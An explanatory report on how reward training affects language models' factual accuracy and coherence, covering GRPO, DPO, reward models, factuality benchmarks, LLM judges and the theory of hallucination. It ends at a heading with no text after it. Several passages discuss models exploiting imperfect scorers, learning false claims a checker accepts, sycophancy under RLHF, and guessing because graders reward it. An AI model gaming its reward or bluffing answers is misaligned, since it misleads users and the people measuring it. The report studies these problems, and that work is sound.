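# Does reward training make language models more accurate and more coherent?

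## Accuracy, coherence and how reward training works

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by estimating which token is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, then train it further so that it answers questions rather than just continuing them. For most chatbots, this second phase includes reinforcement learning, which this report calls reward training. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward training helped turn language models into ChatGPT, and more recently it has produced "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer. It is less clear whether it also makes models' statements truer and their arguments better, because the updates are based only on the score, and nothing in the procedure requires the score to measure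 truth or logic.

### Truth and fit

A text is factually accurate when what it states is true. It is coherent when its parts fit together, meaning that its steps follow from one another, it doesn't contradict itself, and its line of thought is clear.

The three short biographies below describe Clara Voss, an imaginary botanist from Graz who earned her doctorate in Vienna in 1926 and studied alpine mosses until her death in 1978.

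| Biography | True claims | Do the parts fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Voss came from Oslo. She took her doctorate in Copenhagen in 1936 and studied textile dyes until her death in 1983. | 0 of 5 | Yes |
| Clara Voss came from Graz. She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1926 and studied alpine mosses until her death in 1978. She never earned a degree. | 5 of 6 | No |
| Clara Voss came from Graz. She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1926 and studied alpine mosses until her death in 1978. | 5 of 5 | Yes |

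The Oslo biography and the fully true one read equally well, so a reader would need a record of Voss's life to tell which to believe. But even a reader who knows nothing about Voss can see that something is wrong in the biography with the missing degree.

Accuracy and coherence are not fully independent. Contradictory sentences cannot both be true, so a text that contradicts itself can be mostly true at best. Other kinds of incoherence, such as listing true facts in random order, do not affect accuracy.

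Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*, use the linguist Tanya Reinhart's definition of coherence, which has three conditions. A text's sentences must be connected by shared reference or a linking word (cohesion), they must all be able to be true in a single world (consistency), and they must relate to the topic (relevance). In one of the paper's examples, a speaker says that their father is dead and that he has therefore decided to smoke a pipe. The pronoun and the connective link the sentences correctly, but both sentences can't be true in any ordinary world. The Oslo biography meets the consistency condition because that single world doesn't have to be ours.

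Reinhart's "consistency" applies inside one text. AI researchers often use the word more widely, and the review *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) covers both similar language in similar settings and the avoidance of contradictions. It helps to keep the word for separate answers and call a model consistent if it gives compatible replies to the same question reworded, or to a claim and its negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects failures by older models. Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Another model, Macaw, agreed that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, then denied that a magpie has wings. Each reply is coherent on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the replies are compared. A model can also be consistent but wrong, for example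 if it places Voss in Oslo however the question is phrased.

Validity is narrower still and applies only to arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can therefore reach a false conclusion from a false premise, as in "All botanists come from Oslo; Voss was a botanist; so Voss came from Oslo." Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step.

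"Hallucination" has several definitions. It usually means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, but *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) also counts logical inconsistency within an answer. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, defines hallucination relative to the model's training data and input, so a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. A lower hallucination figure may therefore reflect better accuracy, coherence or faithfulness to a source, depending on the definition.

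### The stages of training

Training starts with next-word prediction. The model predicts each token in a text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models identified the president correctly. The later training made the answer more coherent, but one example cannot show which stage of that training was responsible.

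The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model practises the same next-token prediction on example answers to questions, and so learns to imitate them. The examples are all good answers, so SFT never shows the model that some other answer would be worse.

Reward training usually follows, and it makes some whole answers more likely and others less likely. It has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score approximates people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from checking the result with a program or against a reference answer. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. For DeepSeek R1, an early open reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million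 for training the base model. Lambert expects the compute used for reinforcement learning to keep growing.

Training recipes in 2026 are more complicated. The developers of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 first trained around ten specialist models, then combined their skills in one student model by training it on the specialists' judgements of text the student had written. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of all the training stages. Isolating the effect of the reward requires a controlled experiment.

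### One round of reward training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reward training. Suppose the model has been through SFT and the question is "In what year did Clara Voss take her doctorate?" One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The model samples several answers to the question, say eight. Two give 1926 and six give other years.
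2. A checker scores each answer: 1 for a match with the reference answer, 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go.

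If two of eight answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. When the score depends only on the outcome, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, even the tokens of a bad step in a right answer. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

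Because answers are compared only within their group, the model learns nothing when all eight are wrong or all eight are right. The scores are then equal and every advantage is zero. A model that never answers "1926" cannot learn it this way, however often the question is repeated. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves some of the time, typically between 20% and 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions with nearly uniform results. A lone right answer among eight gets +2.65, while four right answers get +1 each. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, but the model then learns less from rare successes on hard questions.

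The update normally includes a brake. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy, usually from the start of the run. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over answers that the trained model writes. An answer that has become three times as likely has a log ratio of about 1.1; with $\beta = 0.04$, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, that costs roughly 0.04 points. The KL penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It has nothing to do with truth, since it holds the model near its earlier habits, factual errors included. Several teams building reasoning models have removed it, partly because checkable rewards are harder to exploit and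 partly to let the model explore more.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without the sampling. It takes a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The log ratios do the job of a reward, so DPO needs no separate scoring model. It is much cheaper than GRPO and has two weaknesses that matter for accuracy. The pairs often come from other models or earlier versions, so the errors that the model makes now may not be among them. And the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. It can fall while both become less likely, in which case probability moves to answers that nobody has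 rated.

### Where the score comes from

In RLHF the score comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a language model that outputs a single number learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, so an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred, and tied answers each have a 50% chance. This works for almost any request, including those with no right answer, and raters can notice when an answer contradicts itself, loses track of the topic or has an unhelpful tone. But only differences between scores are meaningful, so no particular score means that an answer is true, and raters comparing two false biographies still pick one. Raters who don't look Voss up have no grounds for preferring Graz to Oslo, so their choices don't train the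 reward model to score Graz higher. Lambert describes the reward model as a proxy for the real objective, which seems right, and how good a proxy it is depends largely on what raters check.

Checking the final answer avoids this problem where it applies. A program compares a number with the reference or runs tests on code. Style and confidence don't affect the result, and the program always distinguishes 1926 from 1936. But this method needs a question with a checkable answer, and it ignores the rest of the text, so a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets full marks. It also typically gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which affects the incentive to guess. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that RLVR rewards solutions that are both correct and logically sound. This is true of a formal proof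 checker, which examines every inference, but a check of only the final number rewards a correct answer even if the reasoning is unsound. Process reward models address this gap by scoring each reasoning step, but someone has to supply judgements of the steps.

Long answers such as biographies need a different method because they have no final line to compare. The scorer splits the text into claims, looks for documents that bear on each one, and computes the share of claims that the documents support. The Oslo biography gets 0 and the fully true one gets 1, a difference that a rater in a hurry would miss. The self-contradictory one gets 5/6 because the contradiction counts as one false claim like any other. This method ignores order and relevance. It also ignores omissions unless the score includes a term for them, so an answer that said only "Clara Voss came from Graz" would get a perfect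 score. Because the scorer relies on the documents, it marks down true claims that they don't cover and accepts false claims that match errors in them.

### When a reward improves accuracy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for reward training to make some property of answers more common. Their interest is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any property that one can measure. Let $g$ be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The model that best satisfies the objective with the KL penalty is a reweighted version of the starting model, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divided by a constant $Z$ to make the total one. Comparing the average of $g$ before and after gives

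$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{before}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

(Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the coefficient used here.) For light training, the right-hand side is about $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$. This means a reward improves accuracy only to the extent that the score tracks accuracy among the answers the starting model already gives.

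If a model is right 25% of the time and $\beta = 1$, a reward of one point for each right answer raises its accuracy to 48%. Suppose the point goes instead to each answer that sounds confident, and that 60% of the wrong answers do but only 40% of the right ones. Accuracy then falls from 25% to 22%, even though no answer is rewarded for being false.

The theorem has limits. The shift shrinks to zero when the model gives the same kind of answer every time, much as a uniform group provides no training signal in GRPO. Under strong optimisation, a few rare answers with extreme scores can dominate the covariance and reverse its sign, so a reward that favours truth on average may still reduce accuracy. The proof also treats each question separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real networks use the same parameters for every question, so a reward for algebra may change what the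 model writes about botanists, and the size of that effect has to be measured by experiment.

In the equation, $g$ can mark coherent answers or valid arguments as well as true answers. The same reward can covary positively with one of these properties and negatively with another. If raters like orderly prose and don't check facts, their scores track coherence but may be useless for accuracy. A program that compares final numbers can raise the share of correct results without improving the reasoning that leads to them.

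## How accuracy and coherence are measured

To test whether a reward made answers more accurate, researchers need a measure of accuracy that is separate from the reward. They need another measure for coherence. Accuracy is easiest to measure on questions with one short answer.

### Short questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A model that imitates human text well also picks up human errors, and the larger models of the time were generally less truthful than the smaller ones. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so they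 score separately whether an answer is informative. The best model was both truthful and informative on 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the person.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the tests on which modern models score too well for the results to be informative. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) also showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice form without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a two-option version, which they recommend in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. *Judging by the cover* found that even in this version, six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations, help to tell true answers from false ones. A model could therefore raise its score on either version by learning to prefer a certain style of answer.

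PopQA tests knowledge of obscure things as well as famous ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) says the questions came from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers sampled facts of 16 kinds and put each subject into a question template.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. The researchers kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, a reply that names the right footballer but tentatively adds a wrong one counts as incorrect.

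Wei, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers or are ambiguous. Haas and colleagues found further problems, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Their cleaned version keeps 1,000 questions and accepts a range of values for numerical answers. Accepting these ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

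AA-Omniscience, from the firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell every model beforehand that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. They add a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores even though the models had not changed (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

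These tests can also measure calibration. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each SimpleQA answer, and found that the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' accuracy. The researchers also asked each question 100 times. More frequent answers were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, frequency roughly matched accuracy.

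### Which wrong answers, out of what?

Researchers calculate a "hallucination rate" from these grades in several ways. Suppose three models are asked the same 100 questions. Models A and B can reliably answer about the same number of them, but on the rest A guesses and B usually abstains. Model C can reliably answer many more and rarely abstains.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
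| Right | 40 | 38 | 80 |
| Wrong | 50 | 12 | 15 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 50% | 12% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 56% | 24% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 83% | 19% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −10 | +26 | +65 |

Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often a user who asks something will get a falsehood. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure for PopQA and for GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test. Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions indicate how far to trust an answer the model has given. SimpleQA's "correct given attempted" is 100% minus this share, and is 44% for A and 76% for B. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those with partially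 correct answers, and so measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

The choice of definition changes how models B and C compare. C's answers are more likely to be true than B's, but its rate under the AA-Omniscience definition is almost four times as high. There are only 20 questions C can't answer, and it guesses on most of them. This rate can therefore rise after training even if the model gives fewer false answers overall.

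None of these rates is enough alone, because a model can lower each of them by abstaining more. Combined scores have weaknesses too. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that are correct. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts, which gives 42% for A and 51% for B. But a guess raises the F-score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so model B could improve its score by guessing on questions where it has only a 26% chance. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can encourage guessing and suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point, as in the table's last row. Under that scoring, a model that never answered would get zero, which would have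 ranked it fourth of 36 when the benchmark came out.

### Checking long texts claim by claim

Long answers mix true and false statements, often within a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences in biographies that ChatGPT wrote, so they check each fact in a sentence separately. Most later methods follow the same four steps as *FActScore*.

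1. Split the text into claims. FActScore uses "atomic facts", short statements that each hold one piece of information. SAFE, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), also rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and drops claims that it judges irrelevant. VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extracts only events and states that evidence could confirm, and skips advice, opinions and fiction.
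2. Retrieve evidence. FActScore looks in Wikipedia. SAFE sends a series of queries to Google, while VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and takes up to ten results.
3. Verify. A language model reads the claim next to the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
4. Count. If the text makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, factual precision is $P = S/T$.

How a method splits text into claims affects how many facts it counts. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". It also made four overlapping claims about one museum, so one fact could count several times. Their human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, but the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

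Precision is relatively easy to compute because the checker needs to look only at what the text contains. Recall, the share of the relevant facts that the text includes, is harder to compute because it requires a complete list of those facts, which nobody has for most questions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

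SAFE and VeriScore use a substitute for recall. They choose a number $K$ of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and compute

$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The biography of Clara Voss with five true claims and the false claim that she never earned a degree has a precision of 0.83. If $K$ is 10, its $R_K$ is 0.5 and its $F_1@K$ is 0.63; if $K$ is 5, they are 1 and 0.91. The one-sentence answer "Clara Voss came from Graz" has a precision of 1 but an $F_1@10$ of only 0.18, so the formula penalises extreme brevity. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so a model's score depends on the other models. $R_K$ also measures quantity rather than coverage, since any five supported claims about Voss would score as well as the five most important ones.

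In all these methods, "unsupported" is a broader category than "false". When annotators checked 320 claims against VeriScore's search results, the evidence supported 55% and contradicted 2.8%. For the remaining 42%, the evidence was inconclusive, often because no source connected the parts of the claim. VeriScore counts both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported, so a precision of 55% does not necessarily mean that the model made up the other 45% of its claims.

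A checker can also estimate a system's average accuracy well while misjudging many individual claims. Min and colleagues report that the best version of their automatic checker came within two percentage points of the human score for each of three systems. But labelling claims at random would have come within nine points for two of them, because their human scores were near 50%. The checker that was better at individual claims tended to accept false ones and so overestimated the overall score, while another made errors in both directions that cancelled out. Such errors are acceptable when comparing models, but they are more of a problem in reward training, where each answer gets its own score and a mistaken score pushes the model in the wrong direction.

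### How stable the scores are

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited this kind of measurement by scoring the same model answers in different ways.

| Change in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stop crediting true claims that don't address the question | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general factual requests, for models that answer at length |
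| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points for those models, and their ranking changes |
| Change the set of models that determines $K$ | $F_1@K$ shifts by more than 0.1 |
| Leave out answers that contain no claims, instead of giving them zero | One model's precision rises from 0.10 to 0.78 |
| Use a different language model to grade TruthfulQA | Up to a third of the labels change |

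Two runs of VeriScore extracted identical claims from fewer than half of the answers, even with the same settings. Many of the effects in the table are larger than the gains researchers hope to detect, so a comparison of a model before and after training needs to use the same scoring method both times.

The finding about Wikipedia seems to conflict with *FactAlign* (2024), which replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and reported very little effect. It based this on correlations between the new and original counts, which were 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But a correlation can stay high while every score drops by 20 points. The comparisons also differed, because the audit used only passages from the person's own article, which supported two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

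Two of the auditors also labelled 300 claims by hand. They agreed on only 78% of them, which limits how well any checker can do. On the claims where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so it probably underestimates precision. Wrong acceptances were rarer than wrong rejections, but they are more dangerous in training because a model can learn to produce more of the false claims that the checker accepts. *EAVer* (2026), a newer checker, comes with a "False Support Rate" to track this risk, alongside the usual accuracy figures.

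### Consistency across answers

Tests of consistency don't need to know the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. If some questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ stand in a relation $P$, and logic then requires their true answers to stand in a relation $Q$, the model $f$ should satisfy

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

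In a rewording test, $P$ means that two questions have the same meaning, and $Q$ means that the model's answers to them agree. In a negation test, the model should say "yes" to exactly one of a claim and its opposite. Llama 2 broke this rule in the albatross example. Cheng and colleagues also describe tests of implication and transitivity, in which a model that accepts the premises must accept what follows from them, as in the example of the magpie's wings.

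Probabilities allow finer tests of coherence. The chances a model gives to an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the test can't show which. The test also works on questions about the future, because it doesn't require knowing the outcome.

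Passing a coherence test is much weaker evidence about a model's accuracy than failing one, because a model that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies both rules without providing any information about which events are likely. The failure rate also depends on how the tester chooses questions and how large a discrepancy counts as a failure. Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored chess positions in ways that should not affect who wins, then compared how Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, evaluated the original and altered positions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Deliberately searching for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Language models can also give different answers to the same question by chance, so testers may need to average over several samples.

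### Coherence in prose and the errors of LLM judges

Coherence within a text is harder to grade. A coherent text doesn't contradict itself, but checking every pair of sentences can miss contradictions. For example, "All of Voss's students came from Graz", "Anna was a student of Voss" and "Anna came from Oslo" can't all be true, though any two of them can. Whether a step follows, or whether a paragraph belongs where it is, depends on even more of the text. Researchers have people or an LLM make these judgements, either by rating a text against written criteria or by picking the better of two texts.

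The judge's reliability depends on the task. The judge does fairly well when it has a reference answer or a piece of evidence to compare with. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether a context contained a given fact. It agreed with two human annotators 88% and 84% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92% of the time. Human labels are an imperfect standard for evaluating the judge. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on only 72% of about 16,000 facts, but when Wei, Yang and colleagues re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76.

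The automatic grader's errors also cluster in certain kinds of answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues read 300 replies to SimpleQA and disagreed with the grader about only two. But when another person answered 1,000 of the questions, the grader rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of them wrongly. Haas and colleagues graded the same replies ten times each and found that the verdicts varied most for approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, hedged replies, and claims that the information doesn't exist. Training can change how often a model gives such answers. If a model starts to hedge more, its measured accuracy may change partly because the grader grades hedged replies inconsistently.

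A judge can also grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. *MemSIF* (2026) compares GPT-4o's grades with human grades for 11 systems, and agreement ranged from 87.5% to 97.5%. With 40 answers per system, that gap is four answers and could be chance. If a gap of this size were real, it could create a false ten-point difference in accuracy or hide a real one.

When there is no reference, researchers usually compare the judge's scores with average human ratings. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, 468 people rated 900 responses. The scores of OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). o3 therefore predicts the average rating well, which is useful if that rating is right. If people tend to mistake smooth transitions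 for sound argument, a judge that predicts their ratings well will also overrate smooth but poorly argued responses, and comparing its scores with theirs won't show the error.

### When one judge both rewards and tests

Using the same judge for the reward and the final test makes the judge's errors much more serious. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to hard questions are right, 5% are wrong but the judge accepts them, and 85% are wrong and the judge rejects them. Before training, the measured accuracy is 15%, which is five points too high. If training removes every answer that the judge rejects and keeps the others in proportion, the measured accuracy rises to 100%, while the true accuracy rises to 67%. The model has become much more accurate, but the measurement error has grown from five points to 33, and the judge's scores can't reveal this.

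Using a different judge for the final test than for training helps to the extent that the two judges miss different problems. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model using their own faster version of VeriScore, which checks an answer in under five seconds instead of two minutes, then tested the model with the original. They call this partial evidence that the model hadn't simply fitted one judge. The evidence does seem only partial, because both versions look for the same kind of claim and ignore whether it is relevant.

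Chen, Asai and colleagues separated the training check further from the final test. During training, the open model Qwen3-32B checked each whole answer for contradictions with stored documents. For the final test on long texts, GPT-4.1 split the answers into claims, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked whether retrieved evidence supported each one. The hallucination rate was the share of claims that failed this check. A made-up detail that no document mentions could pass in training, since nothing contradicts it, but would count as a hallucination in the test. A model that had learned to add such details would therefore do worse in the test.

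## What theory predicts about rewards and guessing

Language models make false statements even before reward training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that next-word prediction produces errors about certain kinds of fact even if every training text is true. They argue that these errors survive later training because most tests score "I don't know" as a failure, which favours models that guess.

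### Generating and recognising true statements

The proof compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It labels a statement valid if its probability of writing that statement is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

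$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of the test it misclassifies, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with the total probability of those statements in real text.

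Suppose Clara Voss's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, and the classifier therefore labels every date an error. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the model must be wrong at least 99.7% of the time, which is almost exactly its actual error rate of 364/365.

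A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because such a model has a large $\delta$, since real texts seldom continue "Clara Voss was born on" with "I don't know". But next-word training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a nonzero $\delta$ could reduce its training loss by scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

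The theorem applies to any division of text into valid statements and errors. If the errors follow a pattern, a good model can learn to recognise them, and the lower bound falls towards zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that errors in grammar and spelling follow such patterns, but errors about birthdays and one-off details do not. The theory therefore predicts that base models will write fluently but get obscure details wrong. Much of coherence is probably learnable too, because sentences connect in ways that recur across millions of texts, but neither version of the paper tests this.

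Other errors occur because the model receives words as tokens, not letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as tokens such as "EEP", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out. Reward training that encourages longer reasoning can plausibly fix such errors, but longer reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model has never seen.

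### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further mentions will concern people who weren't in the sample. The model can't know those birthdays, so a calibrated base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, which are used here only to estimate how many others are missing.

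The 2025 paper extends this result to models that can abstain. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts seen once, it proves that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min |E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is 12 points with a million examples and 1.5 points with a hundred million, so the 20% rule holds only for very large samples. The result also assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning nothing else in the data helps predict them.

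The bound is a minimum, and models can do much worse. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version that references to books and articles should have a low once-seen rate, because people mention publications repeatedly, yet invented references are a well-known problem. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the once-seen rate doesn't explain this kind of hallucination.

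### When a guess pays

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions about facts it lacks. Whether it should depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

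Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If there is no penalty for errors, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by answering. If an error deducts one point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. At 30%, the model would lose 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), so it should abstain.

Under right-or-wrong grading, $c$ is zero and so is the threshold. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that abstaining is never the best response to a grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses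 an LLM judge with a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful response should get 3 or 4 points and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so guessing may score higher than abstaining there too.

The *Nature* version illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
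| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without that instruction because it abstained more, although it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

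This grading can affect a model through its training reward, which in RLVR often has only two values. It can also affect a model through benchmark scores, which developers use to choose between models, data and algorithms. Kalai and colleagues mostly emphasize this second effect. It seems plausible, but they do not measure how strongly the scores influence those choices or how much guessing results. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical".

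### Stating the penalty in the question

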